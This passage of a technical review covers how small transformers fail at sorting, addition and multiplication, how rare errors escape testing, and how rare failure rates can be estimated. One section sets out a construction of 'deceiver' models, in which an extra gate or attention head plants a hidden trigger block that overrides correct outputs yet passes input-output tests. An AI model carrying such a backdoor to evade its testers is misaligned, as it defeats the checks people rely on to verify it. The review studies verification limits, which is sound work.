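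The model may have learned to answer 1 by default because 1 was a common answer in training. Any number to the power 0 is 1, and 1 to any power is 1. The generator favoured small numbers, so b was 0 in about 5% of examples and a was 1 in about 3%. Unless the generator also balanced the answers, these two cases alone would make 1 the correct answer in nearly 8% of training examples. The models for greatest common divisors similarly answered 1 for divisors they could not yet distinguish.

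Such a default can also hide a gap from a tester, because the model would be right on unfamiliar inputs whose correct answer is 1 without calculating anything. A test of rare inputs should therefore include inputs with many different correct answers and report accuracy for each answer.

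## Digit-specific errors in small GPTs that sort and add

To find which feature of a rare kind of input causes a model to fail, researchers can build test sets in which only the suspected feature changes. Two studies from 2026, one on sorting and the other on addition, used such tests to trace errors in small GPTs to particular digits. GPTs are transformers that read tokens from left to right and predict the next one.

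### Changing one digit at a time

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended using contrast sets to test models on language tasks. A contrast set is a group of inputs made by taking an ordinary test input and changing it slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes too. A model passes only if it gets the whole group right. Gardner and colleagues had experts write the changes by hand, because a program that could produce them would usually have to solve the task itself. For sorting and addition, that program is a few lines long, so a tester can generate as many contrast sets as needed. A contrast set can reveal a wrong rule but can't confirm that a model has learned the right one, because it never includes every similar input.

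Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, used contrast sets to follow models during training. In their simplest task, the model compares two four-digit numbers and outputs >, < or =. The numbers in each contrast pair differ in a single digit, such as 9157 and 1157. The model soon learned to compare thousands digits, but around step 200 it got worse at pairs that differ only in that digit, then improved again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning to answer "=" for matching digits temporarily interfered with comparing thousands digits.

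The training data fit this explanation. By design, at least a fifth of the 45,000 examples consist of two identical numbers, while only about eight should differ in the thousands digit alone. Among examples whose last three digits match, "=" is therefore the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

### Is 2774 smaller than 524?

In the sorting task, the model gets four numbers and writes them in ascending order, with one token per digit. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with six layers and 10.6 million weights on 100,000 examples. When they drew the numbers uniformly from 0 to 9999, the model soon sorted lists drawn this way perfectly. Yet it got fewer than 10% right when the lists had one number of each length from one to four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only about 1 in 57,000 uniform lists has this mix of lengths, so the training set probably contained one or two of them.

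They then balanced the data so that each number was equally likely to have three or four digits, and in two thirds of the lists all four numbers shared their first digit or first two digits. The error rate on lists of this kind fell to 1.7% by the end of training.

To sort correctly, a model has to compare lengths first and look at digits only if the lengths are equal. Zhao and colleagues built three skewed test sets in which length and digits point in opposite directions. Each list has one four-digit number and three three-digit numbers, and the four-digit number has the smallest digit at the position that matters:

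| Skewed digit | Example | Wrong start of the answer | Peak error rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2774, 524, 996, 875 | 2 | 78% | 150 |
| Second | 197, 1234, 165, 183 | 12 | 54% | 150 |
| Third | 787, 789, 7815, 786 | 781 | 39% | 250 |

All three error rates fell as training continued, so the errors reflect incomplete training rather than failures that remain after it. The inputs were also within the trained range, and each kind of input should make up about 0.5% or 0.6% of the balanced training data.

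In the first example, the model seems to treat 2774 as smaller than 524. But the test checks only the opening digits of the answer, and by other measures the model had learned to put the commas in the right places before it got any digits right. At step 150, it may have been about to write a three-digit number and started it with the smallest first digit in the list. If so, it would have learned to use length to place the commas, but not to choose the digits.

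After learning to compare lengths, the model learned to compare the four digit positions mostly in parallel, with the fourth lagging behind. The correct rule uses a position only if all earlier ones are tied, so a model that learns the comparisons in parallel must also learn which one takes precedence. The model had not yet learned this when it was given the skewed tests.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that the skills compete. The model reached 80% accuracy on first digits after 130 steps when all training numbers had four digits, and after 310 steps on the balanced data. However, they measured this on lists of four four-digit numbers, which make up all of the first training set but only a sixteenth of the balanced one, so the delay may just reflect fewer examples of such lists.

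### Digits from two numbers in one answer

Another kind of error lasted until the end of training. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, the model sometimes wrote 6582 and 6689 in the middle, which combine digits from two different inputs. Zhao and colleagues call these mixing errors. They varied which digits the two middle numbers share and averaged the error rates over the last ten saved versions of the model:

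| Example | Digits that match in the middle numbers | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | First and third | 6.63% |
| 1000, 6589, 7682, 9999 | Third | 3.61% |
| 1000, 6589, 6672, 9999 | First | 0.0% |
| 1000, 6589, 5672, 9999 | Neither | 0.0% |

Mixing errors occurred only when the third digits matched. The model and the rest of the list stay the same from row to row, so this is good evidence that matching third digits help cause the errors, though it doesn't show the mechanism inside the model.

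Zhao and colleagues instead emphasise conflict between digits. In 6589 and 6682, for example, the second digits put 6589 first, but the last digits would put 6682 first. When both pairs of digits agreed, as in 6582 and 6689, mixing errors fell from 6.63% to 3.61%. Conflict therefore seems to make the errors more common, but it can't be their main cause, because the third row of the table has the same conflict and no mixing errors, and lists without the conflict still produced some.

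The errors may instead come from copying. The model may find the next digit partly by looking for the digit it has just written. After writing 658, it would then find an 8 in the third place of both middle numbers, one followed by 9 and the other by 2, and might copy the wrong digit. This confusion would not arise if the third digits differed. Activation patching could test this idea, but Zhao and colleagues did not examine the model's internals.

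The error rate also depends on how Zhao and colleagues generated answers. They sampled each token from a slightly sharpened version of the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. A model that always ranked the right digit first but gave a wrong one a probability of about 11% before sharpening would make 6.6% errors under this procedure, and none if it always output its top choice. They repeated their addition experiments with the top choice but report no such check for sorting.

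### From two-digit to three-digit sums

The sorting tests used numbers of familiar lengths, but Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, studied inputs beyond the trained range (OOD means out of distribution). The models trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056, and then had to add three-digit numbers. Most of the early experiments used one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, and the later ones used two layers and vectors of 32.

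A random held-out test would be almost useless here. Shintani held out a fifth of the two-digit sums and gave them to a program that only looks up the result for a column's two digits and incoming carry. The program got every sum right because the remaining sums already contained every such combination. Three-digit sums add no new combinations, so missing column rules can't explain why the models fail on them. Shintani separated four barriers by adding training data aimed at each one.

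The first barrier is the format of the sums. A model that got 92% of two-digit sums right got only 0.08% right when the same sums had extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. A second model, trained on both formats, got 44% right with the extra zeros but only 59% in the original format. Both models had trained on every two-digit sum and still made many errors on them. Some of their errors on longer numbers may have the same cause.

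The models also made errors in the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. A model can therefore write the carry there without learning to add hundreds digits, and both rules fit the training data. On three-digit sums, the models gave the carry a higher score than the true digit. Training on targeted examples reversed this ranking, but training on an equal number of duplicated ordinary examples did not, so the content of the new data mattered and not just the amount. To distinguish the two rules, the targeted examples must have included numbers above 99, so the later tests were no longer entirely outside the trained range.

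The top two digits of the answer were now often right, but the lower digits were usually wrong. Adding examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the type of sum. A control with the same amount of data reached 31% to 42%. This was already far above the 2.5% to 4.5% reached with the targeted carry examples, so more than one thing changed between the stages.

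### A tens digit that is too low or too high

In the two-layer models, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Shintani compared a control with two kinds of added examples, called "tensboundary" and "tenspolarity", using ten seeds for each:

| Type of three-digit sum | Control | Tensboundary | Tenspolarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry into the hundreds | 70.6% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| Carry into the hundreds | 74.9% | 85.8% | 85.5% |
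| Carry into the thousands | 66.4% | 76.7% | 82.2% |

On the hardest type, in the last row, the share of fully correct answers rose from 0.664 to 0.822 with the tenspolarity examples. Results with these examples were better than the control for nine of the ten seeds, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the two were equally good. This is fairly strong evidence that the added examples helped.

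The evidence for Shintani's explanation is weaker. The wrong tens digits were too low on average when the tens column sent no carry to the hundreds, and too high when it did. Shintani concludes that the error depends on the carry, but wrong digits chosen at random would tend to err in the same directions. If the digits being added are random, the correct tens digit averages 6.1 when the column sends no carry and 2.8 when it does.

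The table shows the average size of the error on the hardest type of sum. Shintani's figures are too large to be averages over all answers, so they presumably cover only the wrong ones. The last two rows are calculated:

| Source of the errors | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −2.3 | +1.3 |
| Tenspolarity | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Random wrong digits | −1.8 | +1.9 |
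| Wrong carry from the units | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Even errors in a different carry, the one from the units, would produce the same signs, so this correlation could have several causes. The full distribution of wrong digits would be more informative than its average.

### A digit missing from the training data

Shintani's training data contained every digit in every column of the two-digit numbers, but in *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) deliberately left out the number zero. They trained GPTs on 10,000 sums and differences of two to four single-digit numbers, where zero could appear only as the last digit of an answer such as 10.

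The models failed to generalise to problems with zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0, even if they had first trained on ordinary text. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the models that had trained on text needed about half as many. Enrichment had a similar effect on missing labels in the counting programs. However, leaving out other digits in a similar way caused little trouble, so whether a gap in training coverage leads to failure depends partly on what is missing.

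### Multiplication with and without spaces

Layout, the first of Shintani's barriers, also made a large difference in multiplication. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With a space token between digits, models trained from three seeds got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. A model without the spaces got 1%, although it appears to have trained for twice as long.

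The model predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, the vector at that position has to represent one digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because the vector at its position only has to predict the next digit. But spaces also give the model more positions for calculation and may make it easier to line up the digits. The experiment shows that the format matters but not which of these effects is responsible, and it included only one run without spaces.

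An independent study, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), also found that models with either two or twelve layers got about 1% of four-digit products right after ordinary training. The models got about 81% of individual digits right but never learned the middle ones. A two-layer model that was also trained to predict the running total in each column reached 99% without separators. The architecture can therefore do the task, and separators are only one way to help training find a solution.

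The remaining errors in the model with spaces were mostly in the middle digits and almost always off by one. In multiplication, the carry into a column can be as large as 30, so a model that mistakes a carry of 17 for 18 will write a digit one too high. But the model also represents digits as points on a circle, so a slight error in position produces a neighbouring digit even if the carry is right.

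Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the vector at the space before a digit holds the carry. They replaced it with the vector from another problem that had a different carry but usually the same sum of products in that column. For the thousands digit, replacing the vector after the fifth of six layers made the answer follow the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. This is causal evidence that the model uses that vector to choose the digit. The experiment doesn't distinguish whether the vector holds the carry or the column's total including the carry, because both differ between the two problems.

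The check that Bie and colleagues used to find close carries in addition could help distinguish the two explanations. If wrong carries cause the multiplication errors, the errors should cluster just to the left of columns whose totals are slightly below or above a multiple of ten, whereas errors on the digit circle should not cluster there.

Multiplication errors aren't always off by one either. *Close enough?* reports that when the language model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can't explain most of these errors. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of errors were off by one. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show the parity pattern in the tens digit.

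Both experiments with small multiplication models tested only products of four-digit numbers, which were within the trained range. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, went far beyond the trained range by changing both the layout and the architecture. Wei placed the products of individual binary digits on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits and then made no errors on test numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers learned the step from the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it. Wei tested 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, so by the rule of three the network could still fail on up to 6% of inputs at any one of those lengths.

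## Addition checkers that pass every test and still make errors

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested small transformers far more thoroughly than Wei tested the multiplication network. Each of their models had to answer more than 230,000 questions without error before taking a final test of up to 58.7 million. Some models still failed that test, mostly on different inputs.

### Training the checkers

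The models check sums rather than compute them. Each receives two binary numbers and a proposed sum, which it accepts or rejects. For 101 + 011 (5 + 3), a model should accept 1000 and reject 1010. For each pair of numbers, the data include the correct sum and every string that differs from it in exactly one bit. The sum of two 10-bit numbers has 11 bits, so each such pair provides 12 examples. Random wrong sums would mostly differ from the correct one in several bits, making them easier to reject.

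Each model is a four-layer transformer with about 205,000 weights that reads the whole input at once. Training on accept or reject labels alone was less reliable, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained the models to predict four values for each column with the proposed sum hidden: the sum of the two bits, the total including the incoming carry, the outgoing carry and the bit to write. The model then compared its predicted bits with the proposed ones. After training, it received only the two numbers and the proposed sum.

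A quarter of all pairs stayed out of training for the final test. Every 500 training steps, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran the model on two fixed sets of examples, one from the training pairs and one from separate validation pairs. At 10 bits, each set had 240,000 examples. They accepted a model once it got every example in both sets right, and only then gave it the final test. They collected 150 accepted models at each of three lengths:

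| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the final test | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Models with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors per faulty model | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Most errors by one model | 2 | 29 | 292 |
| Median error rate of faulty models | 12 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 0.26 in a million |

The later errors are consistent with the clean checks. By the rule of three, 240,000 correct answers with no errors only put a 95% upper bound of about 12.5 in a million on the failure rate, and even the worst 10-bit model failed on 9.2 in a million. A model with the median failure rate would pass such a check about 68% of the time. Each model also had many chances to pass, because the checks were repeated until one found no errors.

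The rise from 1 faulty model to 44 does not show that longer sums cause more errors per question. The 12-bit test is 358 times larger than the 8-bit one, so it can detect much rarer failures. A typical faulty 12-bit model would average only 0.04 errors on a test the size of the 8-bit one, so it would almost always pass. The 12-bit models also had less training per example. If no run went past the end of its learning-rate schedule, at 80,000 steps, a 12-bit model saw at most a quarter of its training examples, while an 8-bit model could have seen each of its examples about 90 times.

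A stricter requirement for accepting models seemed to help. In an earlier version of the study, 10-bit models had to reach only 99.9% accuracy on the checks, and 63 of the 150 accepted models made errors on the final test. Of the 98 accepted models that made no errors on the validation check, 11 made errors on the final test.

### Few errors, in different places

The ten faulty 10-bit models made 72 errors in total, and no two models shared one. The smallest test set that exposes all ten models therefore has ten examples, one from each model's errors, but choosing them requires knowing the errors in advance. A tester who draws examples at random needs 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models.

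This number is so high mainly because at least one model made a single error, and a random sample must contain 95% of the test to have a 95% chance of including one particular example. Catching a model with five errors, the median, would take fewer examples, but still about 1.4 million.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then narrowed the test to the correct sums and only those wrong sums with a flip in one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this third of the test contained 65 of the 72 errors, so errors were 2.7 times as common there as in the whole test. At 12 bits, the narrower set contained 80% of the errors in 29% of the examples. This helps, but a tester would still need about a million examples for a 95% chance of catching a model with one error in the narrower 10-bit set, and a model with all its errors outside the set would always pass.

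Long carry cascades are an obvious possible cause of the errors, because high bits depend on carries from many columns. In binary, a column passes on a carry when its two bits differ, which happens half the time. About one 10-bit pair in 2,048 has a carry that starts in the lowest column and passes through the other nine, so the final test should include about 128 such pairs. A model that failed on all of them would have made at least that many errors, but the worst model made 29. The faulty models must therefore handle most full-length cascades correctly. If cascades contribute to the errors, something else about the digits must also matter.

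The way the models work suggests that some errors come in pairs. If a model predicts one bit of a sum wrongly, it will tend to reject the correct sum and accept the one with that bit flipped. This would fit the one faulty 8-bit model, which made two errors, and would help explain why the narrower set, which includes every correct sum, contains so many errors. Models with a single error need another explanation, such as a score that falls just on the wrong side of the boundary between accepting and rejecting.

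The lack of shared errors at 10 bits is only weak evidence against inputs that are hard for many models, because 72 errors placed at random among three million examples would not be expected to overlap either. It is stronger evidence against a very small pool of hard inputs, since errors scattered among only 500 examples should have coincided about four times. At 12 bits, 40 examples are enough to expose all 44 faulty models, so several models must share errors. If the 2,515 distinct errors found at that length were spread at random over the whole test, even one coincidence would be unlikely. Some inputs therefore seem to be harder than others for many seeds, although most failure sets do not overlap.

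Other weaknesses recur much more consistently. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the interference between digits reappeared with different seeds. A tester who finds such a failure in one model has a good idea of what to try on the next. But testing a new addition checker on the known errors of earlier ones would expose few of its own errors.

### Certificates and trigger blocks

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also ask how many examples it would take to be certain that a model is right. The answer depends on which other models are possible. A certificate for a target rule is a set of labelled examples such that every model in a given class that gets them all right also gets all other inputs right. Anyone who knows that a model belongs to the class can therefore check whether it is exact by running it on the certificate.

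Slightly enlarging the class of circuits can make the required certificate much larger. Consider a rule that outputs 1 if exactly one of ten bits is 1, or if all ten are. Two threshold gates can compute it (a threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value). Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that 67 well-chosen examples distinguish this rule from every other rule that two gates can compute. If the class also includes circuits with three gates, the only certificate is the complete list of 1,024 inputs.

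The extra gate can add a hidden error to a circuit that checks 10-bit sums perfectly. Suppose the gate outputs 1 only when the first number is 613, and its connection to the output gate has a weight large enough to override everything else. The new circuit accepts every proposed sum when the first number is 613 and behaves exactly like the original on all other inputs. The inputs that start with 613 form a trigger block. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call a model a deceiver if it differs from the target only inside such a block.

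One can build a deceiver like this for each of the 1,024 possible first numbers. Each example has only one first number, so it can expose at most one deceiver. If a test has fewer than 1,024 examples, at least one deceiver gets them all right, no matter which examples the tester chooses.

A trigger can also depend on more of the input, which has 31 bits in total:

| The trigger fixes | Number of blocks, and so of examples needed | Inputs per block |
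|---|---|---|
| The first number (10 bits) | 1,024 | 2,097,152 |
| Both numbers (20 bits) | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| The whole input (31 bits) | 2,147,483,648 | 1 |

Random testing would soon expose a deceiver with a 10-bit trigger, because it fails on about one input in a thousand. With a 31-bit trigger, the deceiver fails on a single input, so only testing every input is certain to expose it.

The general theorem covers every rule that a threshold circuit with s gates and at least two layers can compute. Among circuits with the same number of layers and one more gate, a certificate for such a rule needs at least 2^t examples, where t can be any number up to the number of input bits. If s grows only polynomially with the number of input bits, some of these rules have short certificates among circuits with s gates, so allowing one more gate can make the number of examples needed exponentially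 larger.

### One extra attention head

The same bound holds for a simplified transformer with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring positions and averages them if there is a tie. The larger class here adds one attention head to the last layer and six numbers to the vector at each position. Within that class, every rule that the original architecture can compute needs a certificate of at least 2^t examples.

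The construction shows that a hidden error requires little machinery. Four of the six new numbers hold a code that marks each position as outside the trigger, matching it or contradicting it. The new head scores these positions 0, 1 and 2, respectively. If any bit contradicts the trigger, the head attends only to the contradicting bits and outputs 0. Otherwise, it attends to the matching bits and outputs 1. The last two numbers carry this signal to the output step. If the signal is 1, that step adds or subtracts the largest number the model can represent, twice. The first operation cancels any opposing score, and the second determines the sign of the result. If the signal is 0, the original output is unchanged.

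### Allowing some errors

A tester might settle for a model that is nearly exact. How much this helps depends on whether the allowance is a number of errors or a share of the inputs. For 10-bit addition checking, with its 2³¹ possible inputs, the general bound gives these minimum certificate sizes:

| Errors allowed | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| None | 2,147,483,648 |
| 1,000 inputs | 1,048,576 |
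| 1 in 1,000 inputs | 256 |

In the last row, the tester no longer has to rule out deceivers with small trigger blocks, because their error rates are within the allowance. The minimum stays at 256 for longer numbers, but the allowance permits about 2.1 million wrong answers at 10 bits and more than two quadrillion at 20 bits. If the number of permitted errors can grow only polynomially with input length, the certificate must still grow exponentially.

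These figures measure something different from the rule of three, which bounds the failure rate of a single model from any class. A certificate gives complete certainty about every model in the class, so it has to rule out even models that nobody would train.

### Proofs about possible models and evidence about trained ones

The theorems prove that deceivers exist within a class, but they don't show that training produces them. Someone who builds a deceiver chooses the trigger and sets the weights by hand. The theorems also assume hard attention, while the trained addition checkers are ordinary transformers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call their faulty trained models deceivers too, but they state that the shared name doesn't imply that the trained models resemble the constructed ones. Nobody has explained what causes the trained models' errors.

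Training may even favour models that are easier to certify. Detecting a particular pattern of t bits takes a polynomial of degree t with many terms, and the low-degree account predicts that a network will avoid such functions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) offers a related reason. It shows that transformers can implement functions with a few low-degree terms in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect, and it connects this flatness to good generalisation. If training rarely produces long triggers, the class of models that training realistically produces is much smaller than the one in the theorems, and short certificates might exist for it. But no one has described that class precisely enough to derive one.

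In the experiment, every additional faulty model at 10 bits added at least one example to the smallest test that exposes them all. At 12 bits, exposing 44 faulty models required 40 examples. If this pattern continues, the test will have to keep growing as more models are trained, and the results so far don't show where that growth would stop.

The 140 10-bit models that made no errors on the final test are not proven exact either. The test covers only about 0.15% of all possible inputs and omits every proposed sum that is wrong in more than one bit. Such sums should be easier to reject, because the model compares the proposed bits with its own prediction and would find several mismatches. The larger gap is that the two checks covered only a small part of the training pairs. Running every model on all 1,048,576 pairs of 10-bit numbers would close this gap and would take four times as many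 examples as the final test.

### Good on average, wrong on ties

György and colleagues had raised the problem of certification a year earlier, as part of a broader argument about the goal of training. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on inputs from some distribution, while exact learning requires the correct answer to every valid input. The two goals coincide only if a model does well under every possible distribution, because for any input the model gets wrong, some distribution draws only that input. Good results on a fixed list of benchmarks therefore do not show that a model has learned a task exactly.

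György and colleagues' main example uses two rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers. One outputs 1 if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other outputs 1 only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only on ties, and a random pair is a tie with probability 1/2^m, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers. A model that learned the wrong rule would therefore have an almost perfect average score. They prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, every learning method has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. By contrast, the number of examples needed for low average error grows roughly in proportion to m.

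The subtraction model that wrote −000000 had made an error of exactly this type.

György and colleagues argue that many methods have no bias toward either rule, in reply to the possible objection that a practical method only has to learn the right one. A freshly initialised transformer treats the tokens 0 and 1 alike, and its two output labels alike. Swapping the 0s and 1s in both numbers turns "greater than or equal" into "less than or equal", and then swapping the labels turns that into "strictly greater". The two rules are therefore symmetric for such a model, and only a training example in which the two numbers are equal can favour one of them.

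György and colleagues conclude that poor coverage is only one of many reasons for failure, since uniformly random data give every input a chance to appear. But a training set drawn from that distribution can still lack ties. This is a gap in coverage, and adding a few ties would remove the ambiguity. Their results support this remedy. For a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between the two labels, a well-chosen set of 2d + 2 examples is enough to learn any linear rule on d bits exactly, which means 42 examples for comparing two 10-bit numbers. However, the set has to suit both the rule and the learning method, and they expect it to work very poorly for a multilayer perceptron.

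Teaching a model the steps of a procedure also improves its accuracy, but the model can still make errors. György and colleagues trained a transformer to solve small logic problems by writing out each deduction. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on new problems from the same generator and was 99.9% on problems from a different generator. A model that had to answer directly did much worse on both. The addition checkers had similar help with each column, and a few of them still made rare errors.

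### Objections to exact learning

The simplest objection is that existing methods already work. Larger models and better data keep removing known errors, and may eventually produce systems that are exact or reliable for all practical purposes. György and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when they could be catastrophic, and that a clear goal would speed up progress in any case. The first argument depends on the stakes, and would not persuade someone who needs only good average performance. The addition checkers give some support to both sides, because replacing the 99.9% requirement with error-free checks reduced the share of faulty 10-bit models from 42% to 7% but did not eliminate them.

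Others would leave the part that must be exact to conventional software. In a game or a formal proof, a learned model can suggest moves while a program checks them, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong result. György and colleagues agree that this works when the input is already in symbolic form. If the input is in ordinary language, a model has to translate it first, and the translation must be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of mathematical statements correctly on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material. For adding and sorting, conventional software is the better choice in practice, because a few lines of code are enough. Small transformers are useful here as test cases for studying learning.

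The hardest objection is that nobody could verify exactness even if a model achieved it, since even comparing two m-bit numbers involves 2^(2m) possible inputs. György and colleagues answer that a goal can guide the design of training methods even when success is hard to confirm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) responds to their call for exact learning and derives guarantees of it for several graph algorithms, though only for infinitely wide networks and with limits on the size or shape of the graphs.

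They also suggest methods that look inside the model. The results on certificates do not rule these out, because those results concern a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. A tester who can read the weights might find a trigger gate directly, much as reading the code of the counting program revealed its missing label. This approach also has limits. *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for an idealised class of transformers that theorists often study, no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes a given transformer produce a given output. It also proves that an algorithm can do this in several more practical settings.

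In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained a small recurrent network rather than a transformer, and designed it for verification. The network adds binary numbers by moving over a grid and reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned from 25 recordings of a correct procedure on numbers of up to three digits. The recordings showed each symbol and movement but not the procedure's internal state. The trained network passed tests on numbers of up to 5,000 digits.

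An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had succeeded on random binary sums 100 times longer than those in training, but later tests showed that it failed on long carries. Papazov and colleagues therefore supplemented their tests with a proof. They extracted a small finite-state program from their trained network and proved that the program follows the correct procedure at every length. Extending the proof to the network itself requires assumptions about the network's numerical stability, which they support with experiments.

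## Estimating failure rates too low to measure by random sampling

If a model fails on one input in a million, measuring the failure rate to within 10% of its true value takes about 100 million random inputs. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can need far fewer if the tester has some idea of which inputs cause failures.

### Drawing suspected failures more often

Let p be the distribution of inputs that the tester cares about, such as addition problems with random digits. Importance sampling draws the test inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes suspected failures more likely. Each failure x then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), so a failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of inputs drawn from q.

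In ten-digit addition, about 3 in 10,000 random questions have a carry that cascades through four or more sum-nine columns. If an adder fails on every such question, a test of 10,000 random questions will include about three of these failures.

Suppose the tester draws half of the questions from the suspected class and the rest at random. Ten thousand questions then include about 5,000 failures. The sampler produces each failure about 1,667 times as often as random sampling would, so each has a weight of about 0.0006. The estimate is 5,000 × 0.0006 / 10,000 = 0.0003, which matches the true rate, and its standard error is about 1% of its value. Random sampling would need 33 million questions for the same precision.

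If the adder always failed on this class, the tester could get the failure rate by calculating how common the class is. The method is more useful when the adder fails on only part of the class. If the adder got 60% of these sums right, the test would find about 2,000 failures and the estimate would be 0.00012, even if the tester didn't know what distinguished those failures. The weights are essential. The sparse flip-flop tests also made rare inputs common, but they didn't weight the results, so their error rates apply only to sparse strings.

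### Failures that the sampler misses

The same adder might also fail whenever either number starts with four zeros, which happens in 2 in 10,000 random questions. The true failure rate is then 5 in 10,000. The table shows what three ways of drawing 10,000 questions would find:

| Questions drawn | Suspected failures | Unsuspected failures | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | About 3 | About 2 | 5 in 10,000 on average, but imprecise |
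| Half from the suspected class, the rest never with four leading zeros | About 5,000 | None | 3 in 10,000 |
| Half from the suspected class, the rest at random | About 5,000 | About 1 | 5 in 10,000 on average |

In the second row, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.94 to 3.06 in 10,000. Testing more questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A plain random test of the same size would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of the unsuspected failures.

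Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that q must be able to produce every input on which the model can fail. The second sampler violates this condition. The third meets it, but its estimate is right only on average. It has a 37% chance of drawing no unsuspected failure, in which case the estimate is still about 3 in 10,000. If the unsuspected class were as rare as 1 in a million, 199 of 200 tests would miss it, and the remaining one would overestimate its frequency by a factor of about 200. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't rule out a missed class of failures, because they come only from failures that were drawn.

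Favouring one class also loosens the bound that a test with no failures places on the failure rate elsewhere. If the adder had passed all 10,000 questions, only the 5,000 random ones would count as evidence about unsuspected failures, so the 3/N bound on their rate would be 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

### Three estimators for rare outputs

In the adder example, the tester already knew which class to favour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods that do not use this knowledge. The methods estimate how likely a random input is to make a particular token the model's top choice. They were tested on small language models, not on algorithmic tasks.

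Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They drew inputs from eight distributions: hexadecimal strings, capitalised word pieces from Python code, Python tokens ending in a colon, Python tokens starting with "if", a person screaming in capital letters, English words, Spanish words, and prompts that match letters to words ("A for American"). They sampled the tokens in each input independently. They developed their methods on the first four distributions and tried the other four only after finalising the methods.

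To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often it output each token. They then selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 times per estimate, so random sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

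Two of the methods use importance sampling. The token-gradient method makes a token more likely at positions where it tends to raise the target's score. It estimates this effect, s, from the gradient of the score, multiplies the token's probability by e^(s/T), and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. T controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise the score. With T = 1, a token that raises the score by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with no effect. The method then draws new inputs, updates its estimates of s and repeats. Because it treats each position separately, it can't, for example, favour inputs whose last two tokens match.

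The Metropolis–Hastings method scores the whole input. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, proposing to replace one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change using a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to p(x)e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score on input x.

The remaining method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the rare output. It records the vector just before the unembedding step for each input and splits it into the part along one chosen direction and the remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the rare output the model's top choice. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the way it splits the vectors only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

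Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
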